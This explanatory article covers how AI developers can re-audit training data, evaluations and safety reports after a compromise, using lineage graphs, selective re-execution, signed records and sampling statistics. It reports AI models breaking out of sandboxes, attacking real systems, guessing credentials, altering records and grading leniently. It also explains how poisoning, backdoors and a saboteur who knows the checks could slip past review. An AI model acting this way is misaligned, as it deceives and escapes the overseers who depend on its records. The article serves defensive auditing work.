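# Retrospective auditing of training data, evaluations and safety reports after a discovered compromise

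## What has to be re-checked after a compromise

A retrospective audit re-checks past work after someone discovers a compromise. In AI development, the source of the compromise may be an employee, an outside supplier, a software tool or another AI model. By then, the developer has often spent months training models on that source's output, scoring models with it and publishing claims based on the scores. The developer then has to decide which models, scores and claims to re-check, how to re-check them, and what it can still believe in the meantime.

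An *artefact* is anything a source produced or altered, such as a dataset, label, score, transcript, piece of code, report or model checkpoint (a copy of a model saved during training). A *compromised source* is a model, person, supplier or tool whose past output can no longer be trusted, whether because of deliberate action or a fault.

### Where models, staff and suppliers enter the work

A language model learns in two stages. In pre-training it learns to predict text across a huge corpus. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, partly with examples and ratings and partly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in a software environment and a grader rewards the attempts that score well. In February 2026, Anthropic listed the training data for its model Claude Opus 4.6: public web text, non-public data from third parties, work by data-labelling services and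 paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data made inside the company. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards) also listed synthetic data that other models had generated.

Outsiders write the web pages, sell the private datasets and do much of the labelling. Employees choose the sources and the filters. Models write some of the training text and rate answers. The post-training of Opus 4.6, for example, used AI feedback alongside human feedback. There is too much material to reread all of it. The headline figure in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers only one kind of outside work at one company.

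An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. People write the tasks and build the environment, which is often a sandbox (a computer system walled off from everything else). The run produces a *transcript*, the full record of the model's messages, tool calls and any written reasoning. A program, a person or another model grades the transcript, and analysts turn the grades into a finding. Outside suppliers can do nearly any of these steps. In one trial of whether Claude helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon, two contracting firms, SepalAI and Mercor, supplied the participants and the accounting firm Deloitte graded their plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Models also do some of the steps. For the September card, Anthropic had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, read training transcripts and pick out those in which the new model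 had tried to cheat.

The findings go into a *safety report*, a published or internal document that argues that a model's risks are acceptable. System cards, which accompany a model's release, and risk reports are both examples. For Opus 4.6, specialist teams at Anthropic ran the evaluations and summarised them, a separate internal team criticised the summary, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive made the final decision. Outside reviewers may join late in the process. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's February risk report twice, first as it originally received the text and then to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make in an updated public version. Anyone re-checking such a report needs to know which version the reviewer saw. Models now review reports too. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a near-final draft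 of part of the September card, along with access to many internal Slack channels, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented anything.

### One source in several jobs

Nothing prevents the same model from labelling data, grading answers, writing evaluation code and helping with the report. Opus 4.6 came close to this. Anthropic's staff, short of time, used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluations, analyse results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from its developer's, could influence the tools used to measure it in this way. The company did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6, because it thought dangerous, coherent goals were unlikely in a model trained by its current methods and had found no evidence of them. That lack of evidence is less reassuring to the extent that the search relied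 on infrastructure the model had helped to repair.

Two checks catch fewer faulty items when their blind spots overlap. Suppose each check misses one faulty item in ten. If the misses are unrelated, one faulty item in a hundred gets past both. If a single model does both checks and has the same blind spot each time, one in ten gets past, and the second check makes people more confident in the result without catching anything new.

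The problem is even worse if the model that introduced a fault also checks for it. *AI Integrity*, a 2026 paper on hidden faults in AI systems, covers half of this problem: a compromised model that generates synthetic data could pass a secret loyalty, meaning a concealed disposition to serve a particular party, to its successors. The other half is that, if the model also graded those successors, it could give clean scores to the behaviour it had planted. Nobody has reported this happening at a developer. The nearest measured effect is Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

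Suppliers create a similar overlap between companies. The security firm Irregular built all four evaluations in which Claude models attacked real organisations, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. The trade journalist Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that incidents at three developers involved the same vendor. A company that compares its results with a competitor's may therefore be comparing results from evaluations built by the same supplier.

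### Accident, negligence and subversion

Compromises come about in different ways, and the cause matters to an auditor because it affects where the errors lie.

An innocent technical fault usually causes systematic errors. Gray Swan, a firm that attacks models to test their defences, discovered that several Claude models had used their reasoning mode in runs it had labelled "without thinking". A default in Anthropic's programming interface had changed, and the runs did not set the option explicitly. Once auditors understand such a fault, they can in principle list the affected runs, which here are all those after the change that left the option unset.

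Negligence means that somebody skipped a check they could have made. The resulting errors cluster where care lapsed. Those places may be hard to predict, but nobody chose them to avoid inspection, so a random sample gives a fair picture. Negligence can be hard to tell apart from honest error. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noticed that some of its computer-use environments, in which the model operates a graphical desktop, rewarded it for guessing login details. The company then audited every environment in that group and flagged about half for rewarding or allowing such tricks. Anthropic explained that it had tested the environments against older models too weak to find some of the tricks, and that it had not rechecked the older environments after improving its tests. Testing with weaker models looks like an honest limit of the method, while not rechecking the older environments is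 closer to negligence, a word Anthropic does not use. The network connection behind the attacks on real organisations is just as hard to classify. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes it to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, and whether that was careless depends on what each side had agreed to check.

Deliberate subversion means that the source intended the damage. The standard example is *data poisoning*, in which someone plants training examples that give a model a fault its developer did not intend. For models that act on their own, Anthropic used the word "sabotage" in a 2025 pilot report and kept it separate from lesser misbehaviour such as flattering users or rigging code to pass its tests. Employees are possible sources too. In October 2026 US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording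 device in an executive conference room. The charge is unproven, and there is no allegation that he tampered with models or data. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports, citing people familiar with the company, that anybody with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects. Such wide access would trouble an auditor because it makes it hard to establish what any one employee could not have touched.

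Subversion is the hardest of these to audit because the saboteur may know the checks. A saboteur who knows that reviewers read one label in fifty, or only the runs that fail, can put the bad work elsewhere, so a clean sample is poor evidence about the rest. The saboteur may also falsify the records an auditor would use. Case studies by Anthropic's alignment researchers include AI agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript.

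The planted material can also be tiny. *AI Integrity* gives an estimate for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens (fragments of words), with a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. An attacker would need 287 million poisoned tokens, or 0.00029% of the corpus, to install a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The estimate implies that the roughly 287,000 tokens the filter missed would be enough. Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, quoted by NDTV, predicts that backdoors from intentional poisoning will be "especially difficult to catch".

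Errors also tend to collect where checks are weak when nobody intended harm, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward, including tricks the grader misses. An auditor who has ruled out malice therefore still can't assume that the errors are spread at random. The diagnosis may also change during the audit. OpenAI first took the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for a hacking attack and later attributed it to its own models' misbehaviour, according to IT-Administrator's *Nach KI-Ausbrüchen*. It seems prudent to plan for malice until evidence rules it out.

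### Four questions

Whatever the cause, a retrospective audit has to answer the same four questions:

1. What did the source touch?
2. From what date?
3. What did anyone build on it?
4. Which conclusions survive without it?

Finding out what the source touched depends on *lineage*, the record of which artefacts came from which others, who made them and when. For a poisoned dataset, *FALC* (2026), a proposal for a forensic science of AI systems, breaks this question down into what the data looked like before and after, which transformations somebody applied, and what effect those had. An access log may show that a contractor opened a file, but seeing what changed requires stored versions of the file.

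The *exposure window* runs from the earliest plausible start of the compromise to its containment. The first known incident is a poor guide to the start. A review of cyber evaluations that Anthropic began in July 2026 put the earliest attack in April. In August, Anthropic found an attack from January in transcripts that its first search had missed. Even counting from April, the problem had gone unnoticed for about three months, as the Office of Representative Casar complained in a letter from Congress to the company. Each month added to the window brings in more artefacts, so a mistake about the start date affects every later step.

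*Reliance* is the use of an artefact as a basis for a later model, decision or published claim. An artefact can affect a later model through training, as the environments that rewarded password guessing had already helped to shape Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic withdrew them from future runs. It can also support a later argument. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the case against sabotage begins with prior expectations, which draw partly on the company's experience with earlier models. A fault in old evaluations could therefore weaken a report on a new model without leaving any trace in the new model's data.

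The basic tool for the last question is *leave-out analysis*, which means recomputing a conclusion without the tainted inputs to see whether it changes. A rough, hypothetical example is to assume that Opus 4.6 corrupted the evaluation code it debugged, and to discard every automated score. Anthropic's judgement that the model could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's job would lose fairly little support. The model had already roughly reached the benchmark thresholds below which that ability could simply be ruled out, so the company relied on staff impressions and on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could do the job. The survey is not wholly independent of the model either, since the employees had presumably formed their view by working with it. The judgement on biological and chemical weapons would lose its automated tests but keep a trial with human participants.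 The claim that Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, would have no remaining support, and somebody would have to run the test again to find out whether it is true.

### Tainted work, containment and blame

An artefact is *tainted* if a compromised source produced it, or if it derives from something such a source produced, though it may still be correct. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), a study of how answers leak into public rankings of AI agents, similarly separates possible from actual contamination. An agent with a search tool, a usable lookup key in its prompt and nothing blocking its access could have fetched the answers, but the study does not count this as evidence that it did. The study codes each possible leak as open, partial, closed or unknown.

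In one of thousands of trials run by an outside tester for Anthropic, Fable 5.1 used a hole in the tester's sandbox to read files it should not have seen. The tester then searched its older records and found that an earlier model, Fable 5, had done the same thing on the same evaluation. Every trial before the repair is suspect, but only those in which a model used the hole are corrupted. Finding the corrupted trials takes a review with decent *sensitivity*, which is the share of corrupted items that the review detects. A developer that throws out everything suspect may lose a lot of sound work, while one that keeps everything it has not proved corrupted is relying on a review whose sensitivity it may not know.

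Containment keeps the damage from growing but leaves past work as it was, so re-checking that work is a separate job. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported both containment, in the form of a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs, and re-checking, in the form of a search of recent evaluation transcripts for earlier escapes. Withdrawing the faulty computer-use environments was also containment, and it did not fix models already trained. When faced with a login screen and no password, every production Claude model that Anthropic tested tried to obtain credentials in every trial. Containment can also hinder an audit. According to IT-Administrator, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model responsible for the Hugging Face break-in and closed it to research, which is sensible but makes an important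 piece of evidence harder to examine.

Blame depends on who knew what and who owed a duty to whom. A lawyer told SC Media that prosecutors would have to open an investigation if a victim of an attack by AI agents filed a criminal complaint. An audit can't wait for the outcome of such a case and mostly doesn't need it. A court may acquit a contractor whose labels are wrong, and an employee who stole documents may have left every dataset intact. Intent matters to the auditor mainly because it can suggest where errors might be.

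### The evidence available

Most of the direct evidence from AI development concerns faults and misbehaviour that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 by searching their past training and evaluation records. The searches kept widening, and Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a later batch of milder cases, including a false homicide tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police while working through example tasks. In these accounts, the models were mostly persisting with a task they had been given. None of the accounts describes a source that deliberately corrupted a developer's training data or safety evidence over months.

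The evidence for that case is indirect. Theoretical work addresses how far a fault can spread and how many items a reviewer has to re-check. In controlled experiments, researchers plant faults and count how many a review finds, but a developer doesn't know how many faults there are to find. Forensic laboratories and intelligence services have had to re-examine years of work after losing trust in an analyst or an informant, and their records are the closest thing to a full-scale precedent. The comparison is imperfect because a laboratory that kept the original sample can test it again, while a developer has no simple way to remove the effect of one bad dataset from a trained model.

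## Theory: tracing everything that depended on a compromised source

An auditor needs a record of lineage to trace what a compromised source affected and what people built on it. By 2010, computer scientists had developed methods for creating and using such records, mostly to repair databases and servers after a break-in.

The map is a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is an artefact, and an arrow runs from each artefact to every artefact made using it. Let *S* be the set of artefacts that the source produced or altered during the exposure window. The tainted set *T* is *S* plus everything reachable from *S* by following any number of arrows.

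Two conventions keep the graph accurate. Each version of a file gets its own point, because a training run that used Monday's version doesn't depend on Tuesday's edit. A model counts as both an artefact and a source, because anything a tainted model generates is tainted too.

Computing *T* is easy once the graph exists, but recording the arrows and deciding which of them passed on any harm are hard.

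### Undoing only the affected transactions

A database transaction is a group of reads and writes that the database carries out as one unit, such as a bank transfer. If a bank discovers a fraudulent transaction a week late, it could restore last week's backup, but it would lose a week of honest work. Ammann, Jajodia and Liu (2002), in *Recovery from malicious transactions*, proposed a more selective repair. In outline, it works like this:

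1. During normal operation, log what each transaction reads and writes, in order.
2. Once somebody has identified the malicious transactions, mark every value they wrote as dirty.
3. Go forward through the log. If an honest transaction read a dirty value, mark it as affected and mark the values it wrote as dirty. If an unaffected transaction overwrote a dirty value, that value is clean again.
4. Restore each value that is still dirty to its last clean version, and leave the rest alone.

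Suppose a fraudster changes the balance of account A from £100 to £1,000. A second transaction pays 10% interest on A into account B, a third updates account C, and a fourth adds B to the branch's total. The repair undoes the fraud, the interest payment and the change to the total, but keeps the update to C. The bank can then pay the correct interest and recalculate the total. The database can stay open while this happens.

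The method needs a log of reads, which most record-keeping does not provide. For an AI developer, the equivalent is a record of the inputs to each training run, not just the finished models. The malicious transactions must also be identified by some other means, because the method only traces the damage from them.

Even with a perfect log, tracing every dependency rejects too many transactions, because an affected transaction might still be sound. For example, a customer who deposited £5 into the corrupted account should keep the £5, whatever the correct balance was. Liu, Ammann and Jajodia (2000) had already shown in *Rewriting histories* that rearranging the log could save more good transactions than relying on a dependency graph.

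### Re-running work to stop the spread

A more general way to save sound work is to repeat a step with corrected inputs and see whether anything changes. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, built a system called Retro that does this for a Linux computer. During normal operation, Retro regularly snapshots the files and records which process read or wrote what. After a break-in, the administrator tells it which action to undo, such as the attacker's network connection. Retro restores the files the action changed and works forward in time through everything that depended on them. It repeats an action only if the action's inputs now differ from the originals in a way that matters.

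In the paper's running example, an attacker adds an account to the password file, and a legitimate user, Alice, logs in later. Because the login program read the altered file, tracing by reachability marks her whole session as tainted. Retro repeats only the lookup of Alice's entry. The lookup gives the same result, so the taint stops there and Retro leaves the rest of her session alone.

This check can save a lot of work. In a test in which an attacker had changed the administrator's password, Retro repaired 1 process and 4 files with the check, and 430 processes and 274 files without it. But when the researchers tampered with the login program, Retro had to repair 530 processes and 303 files with or without the check, because every login had gone through the bad program. The administrator also had to redo each session by hand, which Kim and colleagues concede would be impractical on a real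 system. A labelling model that a developer uses for everything is more like the tampered login program than the changed password.

Re-running also works poorly when a harmless change alters the output. After Retro removed the attacker's account, re-running the command that created Alice's account would have given her a different user number, and Retro would have had to repeat everything she had done since. To avoid this, the researchers added a rule that tried her old number first.

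An auditor who traces a compromise by comparing models' weights (the numbers that make up a model) will find that almost everything has changed. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that hardware noise prevents any two training runs from producing exactly the same weights. Changing the data moves the weights further, whether or not the change matters. In their experiments, they could detect even a 5% addition of ordinary computer code to the data by repeating a stretch of training. It therefore makes more sense to compare what the next step used, such as a label, a reward or a grade.

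### A worked example

Suppose a developer discovers at the end of July that somebody has subverted its labelling model, which compares pairs of answers and marks the better one. The earliest bad labels seem to date from March.

In April, the developer used labels from February and March to train a reward model, which learns to predict the labeller's preferences and supplies the rewards for reinforcement learning. In May, it used the reward model to train Model A, then released Model A the same month. In June, it trained Model A further with the same reward model and released the result as Model B. In July, an automated grader trained on April's labels scored Model B's evaluations for a safety report. The report also relied on a trial with human participants.

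Some older work also depended on the labelling model. In January, the model marked a reference set that staff use to check new graders. In February, the developer trained an older model on January's labels, and the labelling model scored that model's evaluations for a safety report.

| Artefact | Inputs | If the subversion began in March | If it began in January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five monthly batches of labels, March to July | Labelling model | Tainted | Tainted |
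| Reward model | Labels from February and March | Tainted | Tainted |
| Model A | Reward model | Tainted | Tainted |
| Model B | Model A, reward model | Tainted | Tainted |
| Grader | April's labels | Tainted | Tainted |
| Safety report on Model B | Grader's scores, human trial | Tainted | Tainted |
| Two monthly batches of labels, January and February | Labelling model | Clean | Tainted |
| Reference set | Labelling model | Clean | Tainted |
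| Older model | January's labels | Clean | Tainted |
| Safety report on the older model | Labelling model's scores from February | Clean | Tainted |

If the compromise began in March, ten artefacts are tainted. The safety report on Model B takes the least work to deal with. People can relabel April's examples, and the developer can train a new grader on them, check it against the January reference set, and use it to regrade the stored transcripts. If the new grades agree with the old ones wherever the report relied on them, the scores in the report stand. Model B is itself tainted, but the transcripts can still be regraded because they are accurate records of what it did. However, regrading won't reveal any hidden fault in Model B that the evaluations never triggered.

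The released models are much harder to clear. The developer could replace March's labels, train a new reward model, and run it on the answers that Model A gave during training, if somebody kept them. If every reward came out the same, Model A would be cleared, because its training depended on the labels only through the rewards. This is unlikely, because reward models usually give fractional scores and two training runs never match exactly. After the first reward that differs, Model A would have learned something slightly different and given different answers, so the stored answers no longer show what would have happened. Both released models probably remain tainted until the developer retrains them or finds another way to test them.

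If the subversion began in January, the list grows from ten artefacts to fifteen, and the developer loses some of its ways to clear the first ten. The reference set is tainted, so the new grader's good result on it is weak evidence until people mark the set again. The reward model has no clean labels left, although half of its data had seemed sound.

OpenAI has dealt with a harmless version of this problem. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models kept mentioning goblins and similar creatures, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The company traced the pattern to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The pattern then spread to other modes. Such spread is especially likely when developers reuse a model's outputs as fine-tuning or preference data, the company explained in a passage quoted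 in Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. But according to its *Where the goblins came from*, GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees noticed the same pattern when they tested it. This fault was easy to trace because anyone can search for the word "goblin", whereas a labeller that preferred insecure code would leave no keyword to search for.

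### Dating the start

A compromise starts no earlier than the source's first access to the developer's work and no later than the first anomaly the source caused. A *last trusted checkpoint*, the most recent point at which an independent check found the source sound, can move the earlier limit to a later date.

In the worked example, suppose the labelling model came into use in November. People re-marked a sample of its December labels and found them sound, and the earliest bad labels date from March. The subversion then began between the end of December and March. January is the cautious choice of start date, because March is only when the damage first became visible.

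Any of these limits can be wrong. The earliest known anomaly may not be the first, as Anthropic learned when its own date moved from April to January. The December check is useful only if it would have caught the subversion, and a labeller that misbehaves on one rare topic could easily pass. The date of first access is the most reliable limit when the access logs are complete, but with a model, the relevant access may have come before anyone used it. If someone poisoned the labeller's training data, the labeller was compromised from the start, so the window begins with its first label.

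Sometimes the records show when a compromise began. In May 2026, attackers took over the release process of TanStack, a set of widely used JavaScript libraries. Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026) reports that all 84 malicious files were published between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May. The malicious versions still spread to Mistral AI, UiPath and dozens of other maintainers within hours. A precise start date limits *S*, but *T* keeps growing until people stop using what the compromised source produced.

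Logs also expire. Retro includes a tool that works backwards through the graph from the visible damage to the point of entry, but it can't go back further than the oldest log. Kim and colleagues estimated that a two-terabyte disk would hold at least a year of records for a conference website, but only about two weeks for a machine that was constantly compiling software. An attacker who knows this can break in, do as little as possible, and wait for the record of the break-in to expire.

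If the auditor picks too early a date, staff will re-check sound work and may discard some of it, but later checks can correct this mistake. Picking too late a date leaves corrupted artefacts on the clean list, where auditors may use them to clear others, as with the January reference set. It seems sensible to draw up the list for both dates and start with the artefacts between them that are used to check others.

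### Too many arrows and too few

Reachability works badly for training because a training run mixes all its inputs. Each update starts from the weights left by the previous one, so one tainted example is connected to practically every weight in the finished model. In the graph, a model trained on one bad label among ten million looks the same as a model trained only on bad labels. Retro avoided some of this problem by tracking each file name in a shared folder separately, but nobody can separate out the part of a model's weights that came from one month's data.

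Ignoring connections that look unimportant can cause an audit to miss part of a compromise. Taser, an earlier recovery system, followed taint without re-running anything and could wrongly roll back hundreds or thousands of files, so its designers let it disregard certain kinds of connection. Kim and colleagues compared its settings across six attacks. The strictest setting undid legitimate work in all six, and the loosest missed part of the attack in four. A developer who leaves out every dataset that made up less than 1% of a training run takes the same risk, since a tiny amount of poisoned text may be enough to plant a backdoor.

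Statistical methods can estimate which training examples influenced a model most, which would at least help to rank the dependencies. If the developer saved a checkpoint before training on the first tainted batch, a more reliable remedy is to go back to it and repeat only the rest of the training, although this may still cost too much for a large model.

The graph can also be missing arrows, because some things depend on the compromised source in ways that no log shows. An engineer may copy a prompt out of a chat window. A human labeller who spends months looking at the labelling model's decisions may start to judge answers the same way. A manager may cancel an evaluation because the tainted scores looked reassuring, without recording the decision. Someone may post a tainted model's answers online, and a later training run may collect them as ordinary web text.

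Retro had a small version of this problem because it couldn't undo what a user had already read on the screen. Instead, it emailed the user a comparison of the old and corrected outputs. A developer could similarly tell everyone who saw a tainted result what has changed and ask what they did with it.

Records of dependencies are also likely to be missing where work passes between organisations. Retro covered a single machine. To extend it to a network, Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich had to find a way to track dependencies across machines, which they describe in *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*. An AI developer and its suppliers would similarly need compatible logs to trace dependencies between them. Where the records are incomplete, a model may be able to infer some of the missing dependencies, but *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) warns that such reconstructions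 risk hallucination and confirmation bias.

### What hashes and signed records prove

All of these methods depend on accurate logs. Retro assumes that the attacker can't tamper with them. An auditor of AI development can't assume this, because in case studies AI agents have altered records.

Cryptography offers some protection. A *hash* is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. A developer can make a *hash commitment* by signing the hash of a dataset and storing it somewhere the source can't reach. An auditor can then tell if anyone later swaps the dataset.

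In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, Berghoff (2020) applied the idea to a whole training run. The developer hashes the starting weights, the training procedure, the data and the order in which the run used the data, then combines these hashes layer by layer into a single hash and signs it. A verifier can later check the signature, hash the records again and repeat the training to see whether it produces the same model.

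Repeating a whole training run usually takes too much compute, so the verifier can repeat a random selection of the stretches between saved checkpoints. If somebody has falsified *a* out of *m* stretches and the verifier checks *v* of them, the chance of missing the fraud is about (1 − *a*/*m*)^*v*. If 5 of 2,500 stretches are false, a verifier who checks 50 will miss the fraud about 90% of the time. Somebody could also hide a large amount of extra training in one stretch by misreporting its length.

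Berghoff assumes that training can be repeated exactly, which hardware noise makes impossible for large models. Choi and colleagues designed their checks to tolerate the noise. Hashes of the data determine the order in which the model trains on it. Altering the dataset afterwards produces a completely different order, which won't match the saved checkpoints. The verifier tests the match by checking which examples the model fits unusually well, since a model does this with examples it has just trained on. They estimated that these tests added about 1.3% to the compute needed for training. The main experiments used a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, although the effect was stronger in larger models.

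The scheme misses small additions of data, including some that could plant a backdoor. More importantly, it only establishes which data went into the model. Berghoff says explicitly that his method doesn't show the data are free of manipulation. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, have the same limit. *ZKPROV* (2025) uses them to tie a model's answers to authorised datasets, but somebody may have authorised a dataset without knowing it was bad. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, which offers proofs of the batches a training run used, says verification is "hollow" without credible claims about the data.

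In the TanStack attack, the malicious files carried valid signed records of where they came from. SLSA, the project that maintains the standard for such records, reports in *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) that the attackers had taken a genuine signing token from the build machine's memory, so the records looked exactly like real ones. It adds that the build platform didn't meet the isolation requirements of the SLSA level that several reports credited it with. Better isolation might have protected the token, but it wouldn't help against an authorised source that signs its own bad work.

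The subverted labelling model is such a source. Signed records would correctly show that each label came from that model on a given date and that nobody had changed it since, but the labels would still be wrong. After the discovery, the records would still help the developer rule out training runs that had used no labels from the window, and nobody could quietly change the dates or arrows in the graph. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what to sign for each run, including the versions of the data and code, the start and end times, and hashes of the outputs. It is a proposal without experimental results, and it only helps a developer that started signing before the compromise.

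Records of reinforcement learning are harder to verify. The scheme from Choi and colleagues doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data during the run and nobody can commit to that data in advance. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an earlier proposal for checking training runs, also singles out reinforcement learning on learned reward models as especially difficult. In the worked example, this step connects the bad labels to both released models.

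## Theory: how many items to re-check and what a clean result proves

Tracing lineage gives the auditor a list of tainted artefacts, but reviewers usually have time to read only a sample of the items in each. What a clean sample proves depends on how many corrupted items there might be and how often reviewers recognise one when they see it.

### The chance of catching at least one

Suppose a batch contains *N* items, *K* of them corrupted, and reviewers read *n* items chosen at random. Assume for now that they recognise every corrupted item they read. They miss the corruption only if all *n* items come from the *N* − *K* sound ones. If C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, the chance of catching at least one corrupted item is

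1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

A simpler approximation is accurate enough when *K* is small compared with *N*. Each corrupted item has an *n*/*N* chance of being sampled, so the probability of missing all *K* is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*K*. Setting this to 5% gives *n* ≈ *N*(1 − 0.05^(1/*K*)).

With 10,000 items and 10 corrupted ones, reviewers need to read about 2,590 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), an international standard for checking plant shipments for pests, gives 2,588 for the same case. Reviewers who read only 200 items have an 18% chance of catching at least one.

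Reviewers also miss some corrupted items. If they recognise 70% of the ones they read, each corrupted item's chance of discovery falls from *n*/*N* to 0.7*n*/*N*, and the sample has to grow to about 3,700 items.

| Corrupted items among 10,000 | Sample for 95% confidence, perfect reviewers | Sample for 95% confidence, 70% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | Not achievable |
| 3 | 6,320 | 9,020 |
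| 10 | 2,590 | 3,700 |
| 100 | 295 | 420 |

If a batch contains one corrupted item and the review has 70% sensitivity, checking the entire batch has only a 70% chance of finding it. With two corrupted items, the chance of finding at least one is 91%.

IPPC warns inspectors not to assume that they detect everything, but its correction for this gives a sample that is slightly too small. It multiplies the number of infested units by the sensitivity. Here that means treating ten corrupted items as seven that reviewers would always recognise, which gives a sample of about 3,480. But seven is only the average. Sometimes the reviewers would recognise just five or six of the ten, and allowing for those cases raises the required sample to 3,700.

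If the share of corrupted items stays at 0.1%, the required sample hardly grows with the size of the batch. IPPC gives 2,950 for a batch of 100,000. If the number of corrupted items stays at ten instead, the sample has to remain about 26% of the batch, which is 259,000 items out of a million. A saboteur who needs only a few bad examples is therefore much harder to catch in a large dataset.

### What a clean sample proves

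An auditor who finds no corrupted items in a sample usually wants to know how much of the batch could still be corrupted. If a proportion *p* of a large batch is corrupted, the chance that a random sample of *n* items contains no corrupted items is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. An auditor who finds nothing in *n* items can therefore say with 95% confidence that the corruption rate is at most about 3/*n*, which is known as the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had started to report complication rates of zero, and advised using it for samples above 30.

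A clean sample of 300 transcripts, for example, puts the limit at 1%, so a batch of 10,000 could still contain up to 100 corrupted transcripts. If reviewers detect only a fraction *s* of the corrupted transcripts they read, the limit rises to 3/(*sn*), or about 1.4% when *s* is 70%. For the same reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm before giving much weight to a count of zero.

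The rule also assumes that reviewers drew the items independently. It is often easier to pick a few contractors or days and read many items from each, but items from the same contractor or day tend to be similar, so each adds less information. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes a standard correction for animals from the same herd. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (*b* − 1)ρ, where *b* is the number of animals taken from each herd and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. Suppose reviewers read 50 labels from each of 20 contractors and ρ is 0.2. The factor is 10.8, so the 1,000 labels provide as much information as about 93 independent ones, and the limit after a clean result is about 3.2% instead of 0.3%.

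The chance that a batch is fine after a clean sample depends partly on how likely corruption seemed beforehand, so 95% confidence does not mean a 95% chance that the batch is fine. Suppose the source corrupted either ten items in a batch of 10,000 or none, and perfect reviewers find nothing in a sample of 2,590. If the two possibilities seemed equally likely at first, the chance that ten corrupted items remain is now about 5%. If other evidence had made corruption 90% likely, the chance is still about 31%. Corruption may well seem that likely after a discovered compromise, in which case the same clean sample gives less assurance than it would in a routine check.

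*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that ignoring prior evidence and always using the upper limit to be safe can cause problems when the limit goes into later calculations. The paper concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative". For instance, if a developer with twenty clean datasets entered the upper limit for each one into a risk estimate, it would be assuming that all twenty were as bad as their limits allow, and it might discard a lot of sound data.

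### Measuring what reviewers miss

All these corrections need an estimate of the reviewers' sensitivity, which an auditor can get by *seeding* known faults. Software teams did this in the 1970s by adding bugs to a program and counting how many the testers found. In an audit, someone plants faulty labels or transcripts among the real ones, keeps a secret list of them, and removes them afterwards. The share of planted faults that reviewers find is an estimate of their sensitivity.

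Reviewers who find every seeded fault may still have a sensitivity below 100%. If their true sensitivity is *s*, they find all *k* seeded faults with probability *s*^*k*. The 95% lower confidence bound on *s* is the value that makes this probability 5%, which is 0.05^(1/*k*). Finding 10 out of 10 therefore shows a sensitivity of at least 74%, and finding 20 out of 20 shows at least 86%. It takes 59 out of 59 to show 95%.

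When reviewers miss some of the seeds, the uncertainty is larger. If they find 14 out of 20, the best estimate of sensitivity is 70%, but the 95% lower limit is about 49%. An auditor who used the lower limit for the batch of 10,000 would need to sample roughly 5,300 items, compared with 3,700 at 70%.

The estimate applies only to faults like the seeded ones. Suppose 45 seeds are obviously wrong labels and five are subtly insecure pieces of code, and reviewers find all the labels and none of the code. Their 90% average isn't useful for predicting how well they would catch insecure code planted by a saboteur. Measuring the detection rate separately for each kind of fault makes more sense, although nobody can seed a kind of fault they haven't thought of.

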